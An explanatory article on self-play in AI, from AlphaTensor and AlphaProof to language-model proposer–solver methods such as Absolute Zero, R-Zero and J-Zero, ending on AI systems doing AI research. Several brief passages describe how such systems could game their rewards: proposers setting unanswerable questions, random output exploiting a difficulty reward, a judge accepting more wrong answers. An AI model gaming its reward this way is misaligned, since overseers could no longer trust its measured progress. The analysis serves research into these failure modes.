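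Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league and sent 5,277 messages. It averaged more than twice the score of its human opponents and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. These results are for the whole system, so they can't show how much self-play contributed. Cicero also depended on human data, with a training set drawn from 125,261 recorded human games, 40,408 of which included conversations.

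Other researchers have tried to train programs that cooperate with strangers without using human data. Bakhtin and colleagues reported in 2022 that these methods had some success in simplified settings, but that nobody had shown them to be competitive with people in large cooperative games.

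## Mathematical proof and algorithm search

A program that searches for a mathematical proof has no opponent, but it can still learn in much the same way as AlphaZero if the search is set up as a one-player game with positions, legal moves and a score. Mathematics meets both conditions of the hypothesis about self-play, since it has fixed rules and a computer can check a finished answer exactly. But there is no opponent whose improvement would keep the problems at a useful level of difficulty.

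DeepMind built AlphaTensor and AlphaProof from AlphaZero. AlphaTensor (2022) searched for faster ways to multiply matrices. AlphaProof proved theorems, and in 2024 it helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

### Multiplication as a game

Ordinary numbers are enough to show how the game works. Multiplying 21 by 43 by hand takes four small multiplications: 2 × 4 for the hundreds, 2 × 3 and 1 × 4 for the tens, and 1 × 3 for the units. Call the digits of the first number a and b, and those of the second c and d. The player has to produce ac in the hundreds column, ad + bc in the tens and bd in the units. Each move is one multiplication. Its factors may be sums of digits, and the player may add the product to any column or subtract it. Three moves are enough:

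| Move | Hundreds still needed | Tens still needed | Units still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ac | ad + bc | bd |
| (a + b)(c + d): add to tens | ac | −ac − bd | bd |
| ac: add to hundreds, subtract from tens | 0 | −bd | bd |
| bd: add to units, subtract from tens | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For 21 × 43, the three products are 21, 8 and 3. The tens column gets 21 − 8 − 3 = 10, and the total is 800 + 100 + 3 = 903. The first move looks wasteful because it leaves four terms to produce, the same number as before, whereas multiplying a by c would leave three. A player has to look ahead to see its benefit.

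The textbook method multiplies two 2 by 2 matrices with eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so the saving repeats at each level of subdivision. Applied at two levels, Strassen's method multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) call their version of the game TensorGame in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. The game's state is a three-dimensional grid of numbers that records which products each entry of the answer still needs. For 4 by 4 matrices, the grid has 16 × 16 × 16 cells, of which 64 start as 1 and the rest as 0.

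On each move, the player chooses three lists of small whole numbers. The first sets which entries of the first matrix to add together, the second does the same for the second matrix, and the third sets where in the answer the product goes. The program then subtracts the move's contribution from the grid. When every cell is zero, the moves form a correct multiplication method that needs no further proof.

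The player loses one point per move, so the score of a finished game is minus the number of multiplications. A player who reaches the move limit before clearing the grid loses further points, based on how many more moves the remaining grid could require, so giving up early never improves the score.

AlphaTensor uses a network and a tree search, as AlphaZero does, but most of its positions allow more than 10¹² moves, so it samples moves from its policy instead of listing them all. Its search also uses an optimistic estimate of each position's value, where AlphaZero uses an average. Optimism suits TensorGame because nothing can interfere with a plan and one good solution is enough, however many attempts fail.

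### What AlphaTensor found

Fawzi and colleagues call AlphaTensor's games "self-play games", although it has no opponent. In place of an opponent, they supplied problems of their own. Solving a given grid in few moves is very hard, but it is easy to build a grid with a known solution by choosing moves at random and adding up their contributions. They built 5 million grids this way and trained AlphaTensor to imitate the solutions while it also played on the real matrix problems. Combining the two worked much better than either kind of training alone, even though the random grids have different properties from the real ones.

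AlphaTensor also worked on each real problem in many equivalent forms, typically 100,000. A solution to any of them converts into a solution to the original, so AlphaTensor had to solve only one. The variety also kept the games from repeating themselves, as dice do in backgammon. One network trained on every matrix size up to 5 by 5, and what it learned on some sizes helped it with others. Training took a week, with 1,600 machines playing the games.

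AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 essentially different methods that use 49 multiplications, but none that use fewer. It also cut the multiplications needed for a 4 by 5 matrix times a 5 by 5 matrix from 80 to 76, and this method works with ordinary numbers.

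The researchers then added a reward for speed, measured by running each finished method on a particular chip. AlphaTensor found methods that ran faster than Strassen's on a graphics chip and on a TPU, although they used just as many multiplications. Methods tuned for one chip did less well on the other. A measured running time is less exact than a proof but just as independent of the learner.

Sun and Li (2024), in *OpenTensor*, reproduced AlphaTensor's approach at Fudan University and also found efficient methods. Other kinds of search have matched or surpassed AlphaTensor. Soon after it appeared, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer used a conventional search to reduce its method for 5 by 5 matrices modulo 2 from 96 multiplications to 95.

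AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, found a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices using 48 multiplications that works with complex numbers, unlike the modulo 2 record. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. This process does not train a player. DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems and reported that it improved on the best known solution in about a fifth of them.

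AlphaEvolve is not self-play, because its programs compete for the highest score on a fixed test and the language model's weights don't change. It needs an exact evaluator as much as AlphaTensor does. For this kind of problem, a reliable way to score answers seems to matter more than whether a network learns from its own games.

### AlphaProof

Proofs are harder to turn into a game because mathematicians write them in prose, which has no exact rules. AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a tactic, an instruction such as "split this into cases". Lean carries out the tactic and returns the new position, or rejects the tactic if it doesn't apply.

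Suppose the task is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One tactic splits this into two subgoals, one for even n and one for odd n. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, explain that AlphaProof loses one point per tactic but counts only the longest branch. If the even case takes two more tactics and the odd case three, the score is −4, one for the split and three for the odd case. The search works first on whichever subgoal looks hardest. That subgoal acts much like an opponent's best reply in chess, because the plan fails unless the program can deal with it.

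AlphaProof used human data before it learned from its own searches. Its network first trained as a language model on code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate the steps of proofs that people wrote in Lean. It then began the AlphaZero-style stage, in which it searched for proofs and trained on those that Lean accepted.

Every game of Go has a winner, but a search for a proof can run out of time without settling whether the statement is true, and the program then learns very little. AlphaProof therefore tries to disprove each statement as well as prove it, so false statements can also give a clear result. It still gets no clear result on problems far beyond its ability, and it learns nothing new from easy ones.

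### Where the problems came from

OpenAI argued that the key role of self-play in two-player games is to provide a series of steadily harder challenges that nobody has to design. To train a theorem prover, it replaced the opponent with a collection of problem statements of varying difficulty, without proofs. It found that the prover learned to solve increasingly hard problems if the difficulties varied enough.

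DeepMind did the same on a much larger scale. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that a fine-tuned Gemini model translated about a million human problems into Lean. Chen and Jiang, and Nature Asia's (2025) summary of DeepMind's November 2025 *Nature* paper, both put the result at about 80 million formal statements, or roughly 80 versions of each problem.

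Many translations were wrong, but this did little harm in training because a mistranslated problem is usually still a definite statement that the program can try to prove or disprove. According to Chen and Jiang, a scheduling program favoured problems that AlphaProof had never solved or solved only sometimes, and allotted more search to those it kept failing to solve. AlphaStar's league had similarly chosen old opponents by how often they won.

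For very hard problems, AlphaProof continued to train after it had seen the question. A language model wrote variants of the problem, such as a simpler case, a more general statement or a version with a slightly different assumption. AlphaProof trained on the variants and the original together, and by proving an easier variant it could learn a step needed to prove the original.

People translated the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean by hand before AlphaProof attempted them. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the six, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Contestants get two sessions of four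 and a half hours, while DeepMind's systems solved one problem in minutes and took up to three days on the others they solved.

The training also needed tens of thousands of TPU-days, according to Chen and Jiang, who see this as out of reach for most universities.

AlphaProof largely replaced the opponent with problems written by people and variations on them. Even at the olympiad, the variants started from a question that people had set. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) is misleading when it describes the training problems as "self-formulated", because people had written the originals and the system had only translated them.

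The first AlphaGeometry learned from more than 100 million randomly generated problems and solved 25 of 30 past olympiad geometry problems. The random generator did not adjust to the learner's ability, whereas an equal opponent in self-play improves along with the learner.

### What a proof checker cannot check

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose a problem concerns a number n between 3 and 5, but its formal translation says that n is less than 3 and greater than 5. No such number exists, so any conclusion about n can be proved, and Lean will accept the proof. Mathematicians call such a statement vacuous.

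Even miniF2F, a standard set of olympiad-style problems for testing theorem provers, has contained translation errors. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an audit that found systematic differences between the formal statements and the original wording. Reservoir's *MiniF2F* page describes a corrected version that removes all known false statements and strengthens many others that were easier to prove than the originals.

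Research mathematics is harder to translate. *AIProver* (2026) tested how well language models turn it into Lean on 771 items. Claude Opus 5 produced code that passed Lean's check for 89.4% of them, but only 23.1% also passed a check of meaning. Such errors are tolerable in a prover's training data but not in the statement of an announced theorem, which is why people translated the olympiad problems for AlphaProof by hand.

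Lean also can't check whether a result is new or valuable. Chen and Jiang report that DeepMind's research agent Aletheia examined about 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's questions and solved four by itself. It also helped find that nine others already had solutions in little-known papers. A correct formal proof of one of those nine would have had little value.

Scientific American reported a similar complaint about results that OpenAI announced in 2026 for its model GPT-6 Astra. Experts said that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A proof checker would not detect either fault, and no program had chosen the questions by playing a game.

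A formal prover also depends on what people have already added to Lean's libraries. Chen and Jiang say this is why another system handled geometry instead of AlphaProof. The libraries contain most of the concepts used in olympiad problems, but research often begins by defining new ones.

### Mathematics in late 2026

At olympiad level, programs no longer need a formal checker. In July 2025 OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's problems, writing in ordinary prose, within the contestants' time limits and without tools. Three former olympiad medallists graded the proofs. Such training would seem to require grading many long proofs, and The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as having said shortly before, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those". OpenAI credited general reinforcement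 learning, which trains a model on rewards, but did not explain how it had overcome the shortage of graders.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives a more open account of its system, which scored 30 points at the 2026 olympiad, enough for gold. Language models wrote, checked and revised the proofs, with no formal prover. This counts against the strict form of the hypothesis, since the models that checked the proofs could make mistakes. It is weaker evidence about research, where a wrong proof may be much harder to spot.

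Formal provers have improved as well. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two of them, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Another, Aristotle, combines a language model with tree search and has formalized solutions to open Erdős problems.

Researchers have also combined the methods behind AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test based on conjectures about integer sequences, describes an earlier agent that keeps a population of unfinished Lean proofs. Language models alter the proofs, and AlphaProof tries to fill individual gaps. The search ends when a proof has no gaps left and passes validation.

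On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, the largest release of AI mathematics so far. The manuscripts are in 372 groups of related results, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to the Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, mathematicians have not confirmed the major claims, and the independent panel that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed them.

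Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without formal proofs may contain errors. The article also reports that a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. Lean would normally catch a sign error, so the results without a Lean proof need expert review.

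Self-play is not known to have contributed to these results. OpenAI has not named the model or published enough about its training to show whether self-play was used. Nearly all the manuscripts came from a single agent answering a single prompt, so copies of the model were not competing while it worked on those problems, though they could have competed during training. On training, Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* adds only that, in September, OpenAI credited an internal model with solving more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training".

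## Language models that set problems for themselves

AlphaProof depended on problems that people had written. Other researchers have tried to get a language model to write the problems as well. One role, the proposer, sets a problem, and another, the solver, attempts it. The proposer's reward depends on how the solver does, so the solver has something like an opponent that improves along with it. Unlike a Go player, though, a proposer that earns points whenever the solver fails can succeed by asking questions that have no answer. The system also needs a way to determine the right answers to new questions.

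### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, dealt with both difficulties by making every problem about a computer program. A problem starts as a Python program, an input and the output that the program returns. Suppose the program squares a number and adds 1, so that an input of 3 gives 10. The method turns this material into three kinds of task:

- **Deduction.** The solver sees the program and the input 3, and has to predict the output.
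- **Abduction.** The solver sees the program and the output 10, and has to find an input that produces it. Python runs the program on the solver's answer, so −3 is as good as 3.
- **Induction.** The solver sees half of a set of inputs and outputs, with a short description, and has to write the program. Python also runs the solver's program on the hidden half, so a program that only lists the visible answers fails.

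One model plays both roles, and each round of training has four steps:

1. As proposer, the model reads a few of its earlier problems and writes a program and an input, under instructions to produce something different. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. The Python interpreter runs the program. It rejects a program that crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs when run twice. Otherwise, the output becomes the correct answer, which the proposer never had to know.
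3. As solver, the same model attempts the problem, and the interpreter checks its answer.
4. Training updates the model on its rewards from both roles.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. To reward the proposer, the method has the solver attempt the problem several times and calculates its success rate, r:

proposer's reward = 0 if r is 0 or 1, and otherwise 1 − r

The penalty is 0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 for a badly formatted answer. A proposed program that fails the interpreter's checks counts as badly formatted.

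Several later methods reward the proposer with 1 − 2|r − ½| instead. The table compares the two formulas when the solver makes eight attempts.

| Attempts solved | Absolute Zero's reward | Reward that peaks at one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the proposer the highest reward for a problem that the solver gets right only once, although they describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. It gives no reward for impossible problems.

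The main experiments used 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. None of the training problems came from people. The researchers tested the models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks written by people. The table compares their average scores, in per cent, with those of models that other teams had trained on problems collected by people.

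| Model | Problems from people | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Qwen2.5 | none | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Plain version after Absolute Zero | none | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Coding version of Qwen2.5 | none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coding version after Absolute Zero | none | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 (coding) | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| ORZ | 57,000 (mathematics) | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
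| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The mathematics scores are surprising because the model had practised only on programs, though models trained on mathematics problems still scored higher in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues also claim the best overall average for models of this size, 1.8 points ahead of ORZ. That comparison slightly favours their method because ORZ started from the plain version of Qwen2.5. Absolute Zero's model trained from that version scored 46.8, below ORZ and almost the same as Alibaba's instruction-tuned version (46.7).

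Most of the gain came from having an endless supply of problems with checked answers, rather than from training the proposer to set them at the right difficulty. When only the solver was trained and the current model was simply asked for new problems, the score still reached 45.4. Training the proposer therefore accounts for 1.4 of the 7 points gained.

### Starting from nothing

"Zero data" in this method means that people supply no training problems. The model had already learned from a vast amount of human text, including a good deal of Python, before self-play began. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, which is a much harder starting point for a language model.

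*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) trains two networks, both starting from random weights. The proposer, called the generator, writes short programs in a tiny programming language that can in principle express any computation. Running a program produces a sequence of bytes, and the second network, the learner, trains to predict each byte from those before it. The language is so simple that every program runs, so the generator can't make syntax errors.

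The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that were hard to predict. But a program can make its output arbitrarily hard to predict by inserting random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. Instead, they compared the direction in which a new sequence would push the learner's weights with the direction in which the weights have moved over the second half of training so far. The reward is the size of the dot product of the two, after some scaling. Imagine a learner with two weights that have recently moved by (3, 0). A sequence it has already mastered pushes them by (0, 0) and earns nothing. Random bytes might push them hard in an unrelated direction, say (0, 5), which also earns nothing. A new pattern that builds on what the learner has been learning might push them by (2, 1), which earns 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6.

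The learner got steadily better at predicting English text, images, speech and music that it had never trained on, and the improvement followed a smooth curve as computation increased. Choosing programs at random from the same language worked much more slowly. Within 512 rounds the generator had produced programs for the Fibonacci numbers and for geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences, while a sample of 164 million random programs contained none of these. The learner also picked up new tasks from examples alone, and after enough examples it could reverse a string almost every time.

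This is evidence that self-play can teach a model something general without human data, but the experiments differed greatly from Absolute Zero's. The largest models had fewer than 25 million weights, hundreds of times fewer than Qwen2.5's 7 billion, and they were tested on predicting bytes rather than solving mathematics problems. Cowsik and colleagues also used prediction scores on text and DNA to choose training settings, which they acknowledge leaked a small amount of natural data. They accept that running programs cannot, even in principle, reveal facts about the actual world, and they think self-play could complement training on human text but not replace it.

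### R-Zero and the majority vote

An interpreter can check programs but not, say, the answer to an algebra word problem. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the interpreter with a vote among a model's own answers. It starts with two copies of one model, a proposer (called the Challenger in the paper) and a solver, and trains each in turn while the other stays fixed. The proposer writes mathematics questions and gets a higher reward the more the solver's repeated answers to a question disagree. The solver then trains on a filtered set of these questions, with its own most common answer to each treated as correct.

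Voting helps when the solver is usually right. If only two answers come up and each attempt is right 80% of the time, the majority of three attempts is right 90% of the time. At 50% the vote is no better than a single attempt, and at 40% it is worse, right only 35% of the time. If the wrong answers are scattered among many possibilities, the right one can win with less than half the votes. The proposer is rewarded most for questions on which the solver is unsure, so training pushes it toward the questions where the vote is least reliable.

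According to VentureBeat's article on R-Zero, the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, judged against a stronger model's answers. Huang acknowledged to VentureBeat that this was a fundamental problem for such methods. Other teams have measured similar declines in training that relies on voting. In *Learning What to Practice* (2026), people checked the answers to 200 generated questions, and accuracy fell from 83% in round 1 to 65% in round 5. *AERO* (2026), which used DeepSeek-R1's answers as its reference, reports that accuracy fell to 35% by the last of five rounds. These figures come from different models and questions, so only the direction is comparable.

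Test scores still rose, at least at first. *R-Zero* reports that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points in mathematics after three rounds, and Huang and colleagues report gains of 3 to 4 points on general reasoning for two other models. But when Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero as a comparison in *J-Zero*, its scores peaked after two rounds and then declined. In *Learning What to Practice*, scores for a plain version of the loop peaked at 69.5% in round 3 and had fallen to 68.0% in round 7. Recording the causes of the solver's errors and setting questions to address them raised the peak to 72.3% and delayed it to round 5, after which scores fell again.

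A referee's occasional mistakes did no lasting harm in the stone-taking game because they were random, but the solver's mistakes are systematic. If it has a misconception about probability, most of its attempts will repeat the error, the vote will select the wrong answer, and training will make the error more common. The version of the stone game with no winner is the closer comparison, because the vote tests only whether the solver's answers agree with one another. R-Zero can still improve because its solver, unlike the table of 0.5s, starts with a great deal of correct mathematics.

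### Games, documents and deals

Games offer another way to get a dependable outcome. In SPIRAL (2025), Liu, Guertler and colleagues trained a language model by having it play simple zero-sum games against itself, and reported that it also got better at mathematics. The rules of the game determine the winner, so the method needs neither a vote nor a set of questions. As in the older game programs, each player's reward depends directly on the other's play. The improvement in mathematics is harder to explain. A game can't teach a model a theorem it has never seen, so play probably strengthens habits the model already had from earlier training, such as working through cases.

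SPICE (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the proposer and solver but has the proposer draw its questions from a large collection of documents. The documents supply outside information about the world, which Cowsik and colleagues say self-play cannot generate. Chu and colleagues object that methods of this kind remain tied to their starting collection, which limits how much there is to learn and may reinforce the model's existing biases. This is fair, but a large collection is much less limiting than a model's own memory.

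Negotiation has rules and a result that a computer can score, but it isn't zero-sum. Suppose two players have to divide a hat and two books. The hat is worth 6 points to the first player and 2 to the second, and each book is worth 2 points to the first and 4 to the second. If the first takes the hat and the second takes the books, they score 14 points together. The opposite deal gives them only 6, and they score nothing if they can't agree. Minimax doesn't help a player choose between offers, because the other player can refuse them all, so the worst case is always zero. As in Diplomacy, two copies that train together can also settle on conventions that a stranger doesn't share.

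In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) lists negotiation among the games a language model could learn from. He also warns that it may be very hard to prevent drift or narrowing in a model that learns from its own output, and he cites, among other works, a 2017 study of negotiating programs by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues.

### What the model could already do

A model that scores higher on a test after training may have learned something new, or it may have become more reliable at what it could already do some of the time. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tried to distinguish these two possibilities for Absolute Zero. They gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

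An invented example shows why this helps. On problem A, the original model succeeds in 10% of attempts and the trained model in 60%. On problem B, the original succeeds in 2% and the trained model never does. With a single attempt at each, the trained model solves 30% of the problems on average and the original 6%. With 200 attempts at each, the original almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

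The real results showed the same pattern more weakly. The models trained with Absolute Zero did better with few attempts, and the original models did better with many, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play mostly concentrated the model on answers it could already produce. They also argue formally that this kind of training cannot give any probability to a solution the original model would never generate.

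TD-Gammon could start with random moves because a backgammon player has so few legal moves for each throw that even a random player tries all of them sooner or later. A correct program, by contrast, may run to hundreds of symbols, and a model that never happens to write one gets no reward. The proposer is meant to set easier problems, which might let the model work up to harder ones a step at a time.

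The training also made the model's writing less varied. Chae and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. Entropy fell during self-play, but more slowly when they stopped training the proposer. Using the reward that peaks at one half made little difference to entropy and lowered accuracy by 2%. These results come from one method and two small models, with 3 and 7 billion weights.

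A proposer that produces less varied text will tend to set less varied problems. R-Zero and J-Zero both subtract a penalty for repetition from the proposer's reward. They compare the wording of the questions in a batch, group the near-duplicates, and penalise each question in proportion to the size of its group. If 30 questions out of 100 are near-duplicates of one another, each loses 0.3 times a fixed constant. This catches a proposer that keeps asking almost the same question about a train, but not one that asks about a train, a boat and a cyclist when all three questions need the same equation. Li, He and colleagues (2026) call this problem "diversity illusion" in the title of *R-Diverse*, their paper on R-Zero's successor methods. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) tries a different remedy and also rewards the proposer when several versions of the solver disagree.

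### Two attempts to do without a verifier

*Test-Time Self-Play: Scaling without a Verifier* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on a single hard programming problem, with no way to check an answer to it. A proposer writes related problems, and a solver practises on them. In one example, the target problem is to find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor it can share with a group of K numbers from the list. The proposer's practice problems are to find the largest number that divides at least K entries, then to count the entries that each divisor divides, and then to combine the two.

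The proposer writes a program first, then builds the question and its tests from it. Python runs the program to get the correct outputs, so it acts as a verifier for the practice problems but not for the target. The solver gets a reward of 1 if its program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and the proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. The method also reuses old problems that the solver gets right between 10% and 80% of the time. A question may still not match its program, much as a Lean translation may not match the original theorem, and then the solver trains on the wrong answer.

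The test problems came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, and were released after the model's training data ended. The final answers were graded with the benchmark's own tests, which were not used in training. Without a verifier for the target, the method raised the share of correct answers by 35 percentage points. It did better than voting and the other alternatives, except that voting was slightly better where the right answer was already the solver's most common one.

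The researchers had kept only problems that the original model solved at least once in 512 attempts but less than 70% of the time. Self-play brought almost no improvement on the problems that the model had solved in 10% of attempts or fewer. Easier problems were supposed to help the model learn to solve these. The proposer could write easier problems, but it could not write a series of them that led to an answer the model hardly ever found. This agrees with what Chae and colleagues found by a different method.

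J-Zero also includes tasks such as creative writing, which have no correct answer that Python can compute. A third model, the judge, scores each response. The solver trains to raise its score, and the proposer trains to write tasks on which the solver scores badly, with the usual penalties for repetition and bad formatting.

A fixed judge would limit how far the solver could improve, so Chu and colleagues train the judge too. They need pairs of responses in which one is known to be better, and they get them from the way the responses were made. In one kind of pair, the solver's response should beat the proposer's, since only the solver trains to answer well. In the other, the solver answers a task in parts, the proposer assembles them, and the result should beat the solver's answer in one go. The judge then trains to reduce

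loss = −log σ(score of the better response − score of the other)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the judge scores the better response 2 and the other 1, the loss is 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31.

To check the two kinds of pairs used to train the judge, Chu and colleagues asked an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, to choose between the two responses in each pair. It agreed with the first kind 88% of the time at the start and about 66% later. It agreed with the second kind only 21% of the time in the first round and less than half the time until the fourth, then agreement rose to between 70% and 80%.

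The scores still rose for ten rounds. The table gives averages for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| | 11 benchmarks with checkable answers | 3 benchmarks without |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The first column is the stronger evidence because its answers are right or wrong regardless of a judge's opinion. In the second column, language models that took no part in training grade the responses, so the result shows that these models preferred them but not whether a person would. This matters because *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that self-play against a model judge with no reference answers made the judge accept more wrong answers while accuracy stayed flat.

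The judge also began as an existing model, with 8 billion weights, built to score responses and trained on a large set of preferences that people had helped to curate. With the judge frozen, J-Zero gained 7.8 points on checkable tasks and 6.8 on the others, compared with 9.5 and 11.2 when the judge was trained inside the loop. Most of the improvement therefore came from what the judge could already do, and a smaller part from training it further.

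### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had set out in 2024 what a system of this kind would need. He imagines a closed system, which receives nothing from outside, containing an agent that learns from its own output. An observer outside the system measures how well the agent performs but can't pass the result back in. He calls the process Socratic learning when the agent works in language. In principle, he argues, such an agent can master any ability if three conditions hold:

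- **Feedback.** Something inside the system has to tell the agent how it is doing, in enough detail to learn from, and has to keep agreeing with what the observer wants. Learning can correct the agent's behaviour, but nothing inside the system corrects the feedback.
- **Coverage.** The agent's own output has to stay varied enough to include everything the observer cares about. Good feedback doesn't guarantee this, because a judge that always prefers the better answer is no use if the agent never produces it.
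- **Scale.** The agent needs enough memory and computation. Schaul treats this as a temporary obstacle, on the assumption that computers will keep improving.

In "Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games" (2024), Tom Schaul imagines a system that learns from its own output by writing proofs, checking them in Lean and adding useful lemmas to its collection until it proves the Riemann hypothesis. He admits that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty of getting good feedback. For language in general, he thought no existing training method provided good enough feedback. He proposes using many narrow games, each with its own rules and scoring, because it is easier to design a reliable score for one narrow game than for language as a whole.

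The experiments fit the feedback condition well. Absolute Zero and R-Zero run nearly the same loop, but R-Zero relies on its own votes for labels, and those labels became less accurate over time. J-Zero is designed to correct the feedback from inside the loop by training its judge. Chu and colleagues found that a version with a frozen judge kept up for three rounds and then levelled off, as Schaul would predict, while the version with a learning judge went on improving. Ten rounds are too few to show whether the learning judge would eventually drift as well.

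Coverage looks like the tighter constraint. In Cowsik and colleagues' experiment, both the generator and the random sampling it was compared with could produce every computable sequence, but only the generator found useful ones quickly. Being able to produce a sequence in principle is little help if finding it takes too long. Absolute Zero's results also give some support for practising several kinds of task rather than one. Its plain model averaged 43.3 with deduction alone, 43.8 with deduction and abduction, and 46.8 with all three.

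The evidence on scale is thin but tends to support Schaul's view. Absolute Zero improved a model with 3 billion weights by 5.7 points and one with 14 billion by 13.2. Nobody in these studies trained a model close to the size of the strongest commercial ones, and Chu and colleagues say they lacked the resources to go beyond 8 billion weights.

None of the systems was closed in Schaul's sense. All except Cowsik and colleagues' networks began with human text. The observer also intervened in training. Chu and colleagues stopped training each method when its average score on the test benchmarks began to fall, and kept the version from just before the decline. This was sensible, and they treated the rival methods the same way, but a closed system would have had no way to determine when to stop without those scores.

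The conditions are also hard to disprove, because "aligned" and "broad enough" have no agreed measure, so anyone can explain a failure by saying that one of them was missing. Measuring them before training would make them testable. Yoshiyama and colleagues came close to this when they sorted their problems by how often the original model solved them, and that rate predicted fairly well where self-play would help.

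## AI research as a domain for self-improvement

The language models in the self-play experiments practised on puzzles and short programs. A model that could do AI research might improve its successor, which might then do the research better still. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, discussed this possibility in an essay, *When AI builds itself*. The company defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, and says its systems have not reached that point.

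None of the systems that now do AI research learns by self-play. They run experiments, and their own weights stay the same while they work, like those of the language model in AlphaEvolve. AlphaZero could teach itself because it could influence a game's result only by its moves, and because each game took so little computation that it could play millions of them. A program might learn to do research in a similar way if it could influence the results only through its research and could get them with similarly little computation.

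### A research project beside a game of Go

AlphaZero used 5,000 chips for 13 days to play 140 million games of Go. That comes to about 40 seconds of one chip's time per game, or roughly two cents if a chip rents for $2 an hour, and scoring the finished game adds almost nothing to the cost.

A research project has no single result of this kind. Suppose a team wants a language model to stop agreeing with users who are mistaken. The team has to choose which part of the problem to study, design a test of whether an idea works, write the code, run it, interpret the results and judge whether they are useful to other people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) put the cost of an AI agent at about $4 an hour and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. The rough costs in the table use those rates and the same $2 an hour for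 a chip.

| Step | What decides success | Time until the answer | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One game of Go | a procedure that counts the board | 40 seconds on one chip | 2 cents |
| Choosing a question | whether the answer turns out to matter | months or years | the whole project, if the choice was bad |
| Designing a test | whether the result would have differed if the idea were wrong | often clear only after the experiment | the wasted experiment |
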